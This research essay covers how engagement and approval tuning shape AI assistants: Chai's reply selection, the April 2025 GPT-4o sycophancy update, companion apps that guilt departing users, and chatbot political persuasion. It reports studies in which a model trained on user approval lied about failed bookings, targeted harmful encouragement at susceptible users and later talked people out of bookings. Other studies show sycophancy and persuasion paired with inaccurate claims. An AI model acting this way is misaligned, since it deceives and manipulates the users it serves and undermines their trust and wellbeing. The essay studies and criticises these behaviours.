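In an earlier field experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019), telling customers at the start that they were dealing with a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. This result is often taken as evidence that disclosure reduces sales. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant and revenue still rose, so the effect may have shrunk as people have got used to such assistants. But Javo's trial had no version without the introduction, and it covered shopping and bookings, while the earlier experiment covered loan renewals. Neither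 tested what happens when customers learn that someone is paying for the advice.

These trials also can't distinguish the effect of steering customers from the effect of helping them. An assistant on a furniture shop's website can raise sales by explaining delivery times or finding a sofa that fits the room, and the shop profits whichever sofa the customer buys. Measuring sponsored steering in a general assistant would require a trial that chose sponsors at random, as Salvi and colleagues did, and then asked customers about their purchase after they had used it, such as after a flight or hotel stay.

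## What happens when an assistant is tuned to please users or keep them talking?

Engagement optimisation can affect any conversation, including the many that have nothing to do with shopping, because unlike sponsorship it isn't meant to promote a particular product. An assistant might agree too readily, or end every answer with another question, because replies like those scored well during development.

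### How users' behaviour shapes the model

To tune an assistant to please users or keep them talking, a company records what users do, trains a second model to predict it, adjusts the assistant towards replies that the second model scores highly, and compares versions on real users. Each step can favour flattery or needless talk, even if nobody at the company wants either.

Suppose a traveller who has already bought a ticket asks whether 40 minutes is long enough to change planes in Madrid. A candid assistant says it is risky and gets a thumbs-down, while one that says it will be fine gets a thumbs-up. If the company measures conversation length instead, the candid assistant still scores badly, because a clear answer may end the conversation after one message.

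The predictor learns whatever tends to accompany the recorded behaviour, even if it isn't the cause. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the conversations of people who had developed delusions while talking to chatbots. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. When the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already attached to a chatbot probably talk longer and exchange more romantic messages. But a model trained on such logs to predict conversation length would still give romantic replies a high score.

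Training then pushes the assistant towards replies with high predicted scores, even when those scores are wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers rewarded a chatbot for replies that a predictor expected to earn a "Love" reaction. They tested three versions on users, each with at least a million prompts. Giving the prediction more weight in training earned the chatbot more Love reactions, but the version with the most weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. This may be because people often leave a Love reaction when they say goodbye. Optimising for approval can shorten conversations, so the kind of distortion depends on what the company measures.

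The last step is a live test, or A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users. Choosing versions by return visits can favour flattery, just as choosing them by income could favour advertisers. If flattered people come back more often, the company will tend to release a more flattering version with each update, even if it used no user data in training.

### Chai's experiments with conversation length

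Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how they made the app's chatbots more engaging. They started from GPT-J, a small language model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it dull.

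They then labelled replies automatically, using 50 million partial conversations from the app. The rule that worked best for conversation length was to count the last two replies in a conversation as failures and all earlier ones as successes. A reply that gave someone what they had come for would therefore count as a failure if the person then left.

The researchers trained a predictor on these labels to estimate how likely a reply was to keep the conversation going. The chatbot, which they did not retrain, wrote four possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest score. If a user said it was getting late, "Sleep well" might score 0.3 and "Wait, I haven't told you what happened today" might score 0.8, so the user would see the second, even though nobody had written a rule to keep users from leaving.

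In a thirty-day test on new users, the team compared this predictor with one trained on people's use of a button that requests a different reply, and with a combination of the two. The figures are changes relative to a chatbot with no predictor.

| What the predictor looked for | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
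| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 100 out of 1,000 new users would otherwise have remained after a month, about 130 would have remained with the combined predictor. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so it is uncertain which of the best two predictors retained more users. But the predictor that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back.

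Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the largest assistants have far more conversations to learn from than Chai had in 2023.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a larger programme for social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, in which developers retrained the model itself over 15 generations. Between July 2024 and April 2025 they tested eight newly deployed models on users for a week each, and seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in the breadth of engagement and 19.4% in its depth. During the programme, the share of instructions the models followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, so training for engagement did not stop them becoming more useful in other ways. The week-long tests were too short to show whether people later tired of the chatbots or came to depend on them.

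### Training on the approval of simulated users

Chai's users wanted entertainment, and a longer chat may be what they came for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied situations in which what users approve of differs from what benefits them. Training on real people in such situations could have harmed them, so another language model played the users and gave the ratings.

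The researchers took a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that its developers had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After a few rounds, it behaved badly in all four kinds of conversation they tried. It learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, and to encourage users who expressed a wish to take drugs or commit violence. It also agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices that users were considering.

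In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background information and to give harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An invented example shows why training for approval would lead an assistant to give harmful replies only to susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Of these, 40% approve of a sensible reply and 90% approve of a harmful one. Of the rest, 60% approve of a sensible reply and 20% approve of a harmful one. The average approval rate is 59.6% if everyone gets sensible replies and 21.4% if everyone gets harmful ones. It is highest, at 60.6%, if only the susceptible users get harmful replies. A developer who watched only the average would see a small improvement.

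Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the lying, but the assistant learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly did not detect the change, and safety training sometimes improved a model's test scores without making it less harmful.

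The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a developer can't assume a model will ignore users who reward harmful replies just because there are few of them. The researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful replies would be rewarded, and they concede that one of the four set-ups was unrealistic, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people reward such replies, or that any commercial assistant has learned to find them.

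### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

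Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in weights can be enough to favour flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal has only 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

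The new version did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in live tests with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to four employees, users in the live tests preferred the replies of the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

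The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going. According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI released the model because the figures from users were good. Its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

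OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users quickly complained about absurd praise. One person asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also found that the model fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

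OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over such problems even when live tests looked good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, welcomed the disclosure but thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

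The rollback did not end the problem, because it returned ChatGPT to a version from late March. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had said were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The March version remained the default until August, when the less validating GPT-5 replaced it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often such crises happen or how many of them sycophancy caused, since some of these people might have become ill anyway.

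OpenAI trained the model partly on approval. It first considered usage figures at the last step, when it chose between finished versions and picked the one that did well on approval and return visits. Neither OpenAI nor the Times says that the company trained the model to bring people back.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

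The team then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot, which endorsed the actions of only half of them. On seven-point scales, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship than the others did. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

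Participants across the experiments nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that trained an assistant on such ratings would push it towards the kind of reply that made people less willing to apologise. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a human made them think less of it but did not reduce its influence.

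The experiments compared flattering replies only with replies that disapproved of what people had done, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, which makes a neutral version hard to build.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from an experiment that also included people who used no chatbot. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either after talking to a chatbot or without one. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

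Talking to the chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 SD closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected the two sides to end up further apart, as they should have if flattery hardened people's views. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When the chatbot was instructed to flatter people more, the gap narrowed less, but they still ended up no further apart than people who had no chatbot.

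Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn something from the chatbot and roughly allow for its bias. That may work better for an investment than for a quarrel. A chatbot can supply facts about risk that the user had not considered, but it gets only one side of a quarrel and can add little about what the other person thinks. The two experiments also measured different things, and neither followed up on whether people made up with the other person or regretted their decisions.

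### Whether the market rewards more flattery

Cheng and colleagues fear that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy because users like it. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Participants were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weak.

These findings are consistent if people like some validation but dislike too much. Cheng's participants compared an affirming chatbot with a disapproving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann made an already flattering chatbot flatter more. If so, a company that optimised for approval would stop at the amount of flattery users like best, which could still be more than is good for them.

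Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, so sycophancy was still normal in October 2026. Newer models showed no upward trend, so companies had not been steadily increasing it. The comparison covers only first replies about the experiment's 30 decisions, so a model could do well on it and still become sycophantic after an hour's conversation about a divorce. Cheng and colleagues tested more personal questions, but on older models such as GPT-4o, so their 51% figure does not describe current models.

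### Heavy use, loneliness and attachment

In a four-week trial, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

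Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation, because the researchers did not decide how long people would talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and then turned to the chatbot for company.

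Random assignment did affect how long people used ChatGPT. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Voice users were also slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but only in an analysis that adjusted for time spent. Because the voice affected time spent, adjusting for it could introduce bias that random assignment would otherwise prevent. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, as did socialising, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes.

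*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides stronger evidence about attachment, from randomised trials with 3,534 people. The researchers altered models' internal activity to vary how strongly the models sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, yet they showed growing signs of attachment and increasingly intended to seek AI companionship. The researchers found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. Models that sought a relationship moderately were the most appealing and produced the most attachment.

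*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports more favourable results from a shorter experiment. Over a week, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot, and they were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. People can feel relief after a conversation without any lasting benefit after a month, and that relief gives them a reason to keep returning even if their lives do not improve.

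### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

People often tell a chatbot that they are leaving, which gives it a chance to persuade them to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections of chats, and more often in long conversations. They then tested six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai, by having a language model play a user who chatted briefly and said goodbye, 1,200 times in all.

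In 37% of cases, the app replied with an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others tried to tempt the user to stay with something interesting, such as a selfie the chatbot claimed to have taken.

In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally do very little after a goodbye, so a large multiple may amount to a few extra messages. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive.

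The audit shows what the apps did, but not why. A developer could have asked for clingy characters in a system prompt, or the models could have learned the behaviour from fiction. Training for longer conversations could also produce it, because under Chai's labelling rule, a reply counts as a success if it gets a departing user to send two more messages.

### Why a quick answer might bring people back

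A company that wants loyal users does not necessarily want long conversations. A traveller who gets the right answer about a connection in one message may come back to ask about hotels, while one who has to deal with three chatty questions from the assistant may switch to another.

Chai's results give this argument some support, even though they come from an entertainment app. Choosing replies that people were unlikely to reject barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as choosing replies that were likely to keep people talking. Irvine and colleagues also found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by about 3%, so even conversation length partly reflects good service. The reactions to clinging goodbyes and extra flattery also give the argument some support.

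These results suggest that competition discourages tactics that annoy people but protects them less from tactics they like or don't notice. HH brought people back more often in OpenAI's tests, and the relationship-seeking models increased attachment while enjoyment fell. Research still lacks a trial that gives people either a brisk or a talkative general assistant for several months and measures how many of their problems get solved as well as how often they return.

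### What OpenAI's promise about time leaves open

OpenAI says in its advertising principles that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The company could keep that promise and still choose models by how often people return. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that it pays attention to return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful enough to use again. In October 2025, three months before OpenAI published the principles, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer new model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

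More return visits can easily mean more time. Someone who switches from one 20-minute conversation a week to five minutes every day spends 35 minutes a week with the assistant instead of 20. The company also gets seven occasions a week to show this person an advertisement instead of one. Other common measures are just as ambiguous.

| Measure | A good reason for it to rise | A bad reason for it to rise |
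|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up ratings | The answers are right | The answers are flattering |
| Daily return visits | The assistant can help with more tasks | People feel attached to it |
| Messages per conversation | People bring harder problems | Replies hold back part of the answer |
| Subscription renewals | The paid plan is worth its price | People fear losing a companion |

OpenAI's internal records could largely settle whether it keeps to the spirit of the promise. They would show which signals the company rewards in training, how much weight each one has, and which measures it compares in live tests. The most informative cases would be versions that brought people back more often but gave worse advice. In April 2025 the company released such a version and withdrew it within days. OpenAI could document whether it has since rejected one before release because of its worse advice, despite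 good usage figures.

OpenAI could test the effect directly by giving a random group of users, for several months, a version of ChatGPT trained and selected without any usage or approval data. If people with the standard version spent more time on ChatGPT but solved no more of their problems, the company's tuning would be prolonging use, whatever target it had set. Outsiders can put the same questions to successive versions and count how many replies end with an offer to continue. A rise would be a reason to ask OpenAI for its records, but it could also happen because users find such offers helpful and rate them highly.

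## How far does evidence from feeds apply to conversation?

Researchers have altered people's feeds in everyday use for weeks or months, whereas most experiments on assistants last minutes and use tasks that the researchers set. Where nobody has measured an effect in dialogue, the feed results can serve as a guide, but they are much more reliable for some parts of the effect than for others.

### What the total effect depends on

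How far steering moves a person depends on how much it changes what the person meets, how strongly each changed encounter acts, how often such encounters recur, and how long the effect lasts. An encounter here is one post in a feed or one conversation with an assistant. Suppose a person has n encounters a month and steering changes a share s of them. Each changed encounter shifts the person's view by e points, and a fraction k of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. Every month then adds s × n × e to whatever is left from earlier months, and the total levels off at

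s × n × e ÷ (1 − k)

In an invented example, a feed user sees 3,000 posts a month, steering changes 10% of them, and each changed post has an effect of 0.005 points. An assistant's user has one relevant conversation a month, steering changes a quarter of these conversations, and each changed conversation has an effect of 3 points. With k at 0.4 in both cases, the feed moves its user 2.5 points and the assistant moves its user 1.25, although a changed conversation has 600 times the effect of a changed post. If the assistant's user has four such conversations a month instead of one, the assistant's effect rises to 5 points, twice the feed's.

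| Quantity | Feeds | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Change in what people meet | Measured, for example on X, where ranking showed conservative posts about 20% more often | Measured only where researchers wrote the instruction |
| Strength of one encounter | Measured mainly as immediate reactions to single posts | Measured for deliberate persuasion, but hardly at all for ordinary answers |
| Recurrence | High, and browser extensions can count it | Unknown for steered answers |
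| Duration | Little measured once feeds return to normal | Measured up to ten months after a conversation |

### A conversation against a single message

Ranking can put a message in front of someone, but a conversational assistant can also reply to their objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much replying adds to persuasion by comparing conversations with static messages. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by a model instead of talking to it.

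In the version of their paper that *Science* accepted, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a written message from GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them 3.6 points further, or about 50% more. For GPT-4o, the gain from conversation was 2.9 points. The GPT-4.5 comparison probably gives the most useful single number for applying results from feeds to chat. It still mixes the effect of the format with the effect of the amount of argument, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and most people can read a 200-word message in about one.

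*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues used a much larger sample than earlier studies that had found no difference, and a small sample can easily miss a gain of three points.

Campaign videos are closer to what a feed carries. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and a chat with one of four models raised it by 20.3. An earlier study in a similar setting, with an older model, found no significant difference between the two. The chat was again longer, with the chatbot typically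 writing about 600 words.

### What made models more persuasive and less accurate

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive instruction told the model to supply facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Across the instructions they tried, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points.

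The researchers also selected replies the way Chai did, from at least 12 candidates at each turn, but their predictor estimated how far each reply would change someone's mind. This added 2.3 points for openly available models, and it let a small model that runs on a laptop match a version of GPT-4o.

Ordinary tuning by a developer mattered more than either of these. The GPT-4o of 27 March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the GPT-4o of August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Judging by its date, the March version was probably the one OpenAI restored to ChatGPT after withdrawing the sycophantic update in April. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive, so a company could change how strongly its assistant influences people without intending to.

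Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March version to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of the persuasion rather than a cause of it. In a separate test, telling a model to invent its evidence produced more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

A later series of experiments supports the idea that volume matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the issues and prepared for them. The models averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models'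 claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and they did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Chen and colleagues found that instructing a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. The exact wording from the 2025 experiments helped Claude and Grok, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The number of claims a model makes explains much of its persuasiveness, but this pattern doesn't hold for every new release.

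### Voters in three countries

In a *Nature* paper of December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for presidential or party candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the results. Among more than 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

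The American figure of 3.9 is roughly four times the effect that other researchers measured for traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. But an advertisement takes half a minute and a campaign can repeat it for weeks, whereas these participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. The gap between countries may come from how well people knew the candidates. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson found a similar pattern in their search experiments, where voters who knew the candidates shifted much less.

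Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality. Chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them warier or more attentive. Users would not have that knowledge if a sponsor's instruction were hidden.

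### How much of the shift survives

After a month, about a third of Lin's effect remained, as did between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment. For the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again five to ten months later. By then the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero.

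These figures don't fit the steady decay in the formula above. If 40% of a shift survived each month, only about 1% would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten, yet about a seventh did. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and participants, but it suggests that most of a shift fades quickly while a small part lasts. If so, a month's follow-up is a poor basis for estimating what remains after a year.

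All of these findings concern what happens after a brief encounter, usually a single conversation on the issue. An assistant that favours the same position every week could keep renewing the effect, or its users could get used to the argument and stop responding. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated exposure among the open questions, and it matters more for a deployed assistant than the size of the first shift in opinion.

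### Getting people into the conversation

The experimenters paid people to talk about politics with a machine. Few people would choose to do so unpaid, and reaching those who might is expensive. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on digital campaigning, stresses that a message's impact depends on how many people it reaches as well as on its effect per person.

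*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses simulations to estimate that, including the cost of getting people to engage, chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This makes chatbots cheaper, but not vastly more powerful. The paper concludes that they did not yet pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion because exposure was hard to scale.

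The estimate is for a campaign that has to find its audience, whereas a company that runs a popular assistant already has one. Somebody who asks for a flight to Lisbon has started a conversation about what the airline sells, without the airline paying to reach them. The usual reassurance about exposure is therefore much weaker for commercial steering by the assistant's operator than for an outside political campaign.

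### What plausibly carries over

In both feeds and conversation, a measure that a company optimises can drift away from what users want. Chai's app and the GPT-4o update are examples from conversation, so this point does not depend on extrapolating from feeds.

Extending the asymmetry on X to assistants is more of a prediction. Switching ranking off did not undo its effects, and Gauthier and colleagues traced this to the accounts people had followed while it was on. An assistant has no list of followed accounts, but it may have a memory of earlier conversations. If a sponsored hotel entered that memory as a traveller's favourite, removing the sponsor's instruction would leave the favourite in place. The traveller may also have formed a habit of asking the assistant first. So a comparison that switches advertising off for existing users could miss an effect that would show up in new users.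 This is plausible, but nobody has tested it in an assistant.

Results also depend on the platform and the outcome in dialogue, at least as much as they do in feeds. Claude was the most persuasive model family in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and Grok was the least. Results can differ even more between outcomes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which models asked people to sign real petitions. In the second, a conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

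The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, the instruction to supply information about the issue was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst of eight at getting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. On X, ranking changed views about current events but not feelings about the parties. If a study of an assistant measured only opinions, it could miss a change in what people do.

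### What does not carry over

A feed chooses among posts that other people have written, so Pisani and colleagues could model what the recommender shows separately from how users respond, and change one while holding the other fixed. In their simulations, changing what people saw affected the structure of the debate more than changing how they responded. An assistant's operator can't separate the two as cleanly, because one sentence in a system prompt changes both which hotels the assistant names and how appealing each one sounds.

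People also use assistants and feeds for different reasons. Someone who asks an assistant which flight to take wants advice, often has no second opinion to hand, and may accept the first reasonable answer, whereas someone scrolling past an airline's video hasn't asked for advice and can easily ignore it. The political experiments don't capture this difference either, because the researchers picked the topic and the model argued a case. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and persuaded them less when they thought it was biased. An assistant that people believe to be neutral therefore has more influence that could be sold to sponsors, but it could lose that influence if people came to think it was biased.

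Researchers who study feeds can compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. The chronological feed isn't an ideal baseline, since it showed people more untrustworthy content in the Facebook experiment, but anyone can define it without judging which posts are good. An assistant's answer to "Which hotel should I book?" has no equivalent baseline. A researcher could compare it with the same model's answer without the sponsor's instruction, with an answer from last year's model or a rival's, or with a human travel agent's. Each comparison gives a different estimate of the steering.

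In most of the persuasion experiments, the control group discusses something unrelated. The experiments therefore compare persuasion with no persuasion, whereas a user of a steered assistant would otherwise have received an ordinary answer to the same question. Comparing steered answers with ordinary ones might show a smaller effect, because ordinary answers can also shift opinions.

Social spread is weaker too. A steered reply normally reaches one person, earns no reposts and wins its author no followers who would encourage more of the same. Some replies do spread, because people repeat what they learn, paste answers into posts and bring Grok into public arguments on X. A popular assistant can also give millions of people the same slant at once, without anyone passing it on. When researchers compare two groups of users, weaker spread makes the difference between them a better estimate of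 the true effect than it is for feeds, where Joseph Bak-Coleman, Stephan Lewandowsky and their colleagues argued that friends in the two groups influence each other.

### Why chat is not seven times as powerful

Standardised effect sizes look like a way around these difficulties. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book when a search page put it at the top, and 61.2% did when a chatbot argued for it. Cohen's h, a common measure of the distance between two percentages, turns each percentage p into an angle, 2 × arcsin(√p), and subtracts one from the other:

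2 × arcsin(√0.612) − 2 × arcsin(√0.224) = 1.80 − 0.99 = 0.81

Switching on X's ranking moved people's political views by 0.12 SD. The figure for chat, 0.81, is nearly seven times as large, so a journalist could claim that chat is seven times as powerful as a feed.

The two experiments are hard to compare mainly because they differ in format and in almost everything else. The readers made a new choice about a cheap book, with no earlier opinion to defend, minutes after a chatbot had followed an instruction to persuade them. The users of X had settled views about a war and a former president, and the researchers surveyed them after seven weeks of ordinary ranking, which promoted many kinds of post for many reasons. The difference in units is a smaller problem. On X, the rise in the share of people who found the investigations into Trump unacceptable gives an h of 0.13, close to the 0.12 SD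 for the whole index.

Fairer comparisons exist, one of them in the book experiment itself.

| What changed | Outcome | Standardised size |
|---|---|---|
| X's ranking switched on | Index of political views | 0.12 SD |
| X's ranking switched on | Trump investigations unacceptable, 19.6% to 25.2% | h = 0.13 |
| Search placement to chat placement | Sponsored book chosen, 22.4% to 26.8% | h = 0.10 |
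| Search placement to chat persuasion | Sponsored book chosen, 22.4% to 61.2% | h = 0.81 |
| Unrelated chat to persuasive chat | Support for a petition | 0.15 standardised units |

With placement alone, moving from search to chat gives an h of only 0.10, so the large figure comes from the instruction to persuade. The last row, from the second experiment in the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, shows the effect of such an instruction on political opinions. Even that figure may overstate the effect of dialogue, because the researchers standardised the change in each person's answers, and changes usually vary less than the answers themselves.

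Deliberate persuasion in a chat had about as large an immediate effect on political support as seven weeks of ranking on X had on political views. This doesn't show that the two are equally powerful, because the X result followed weeks of exposure, while a single conversation loses most of its effect within a month. A reliable comparison would require measuring both formats with the same people, outcome and period.

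### An experiment that would answer the question

The missing evidence is a randomised trial inside a deployed assistant. It would assign accounts to different answer policies, which cover everything that determines a reply, from the training signals and model version to the system prompt. The trial would compare the standard version with one that developers had trained and selected without data on use, approval or income, and would also compare accounts with and without advertisements. Combining these comparisons would create four groups and show whether advertising has a larger effect when the assistant's tuning has already made its answers more engaging.

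The trial should last at least six months, with a random subset of each group switching policy halfway through. This would test whether the asymmetry on X also appears in dialogue. New users need a separate analysis because existing users already have habits shaped by the standard version.

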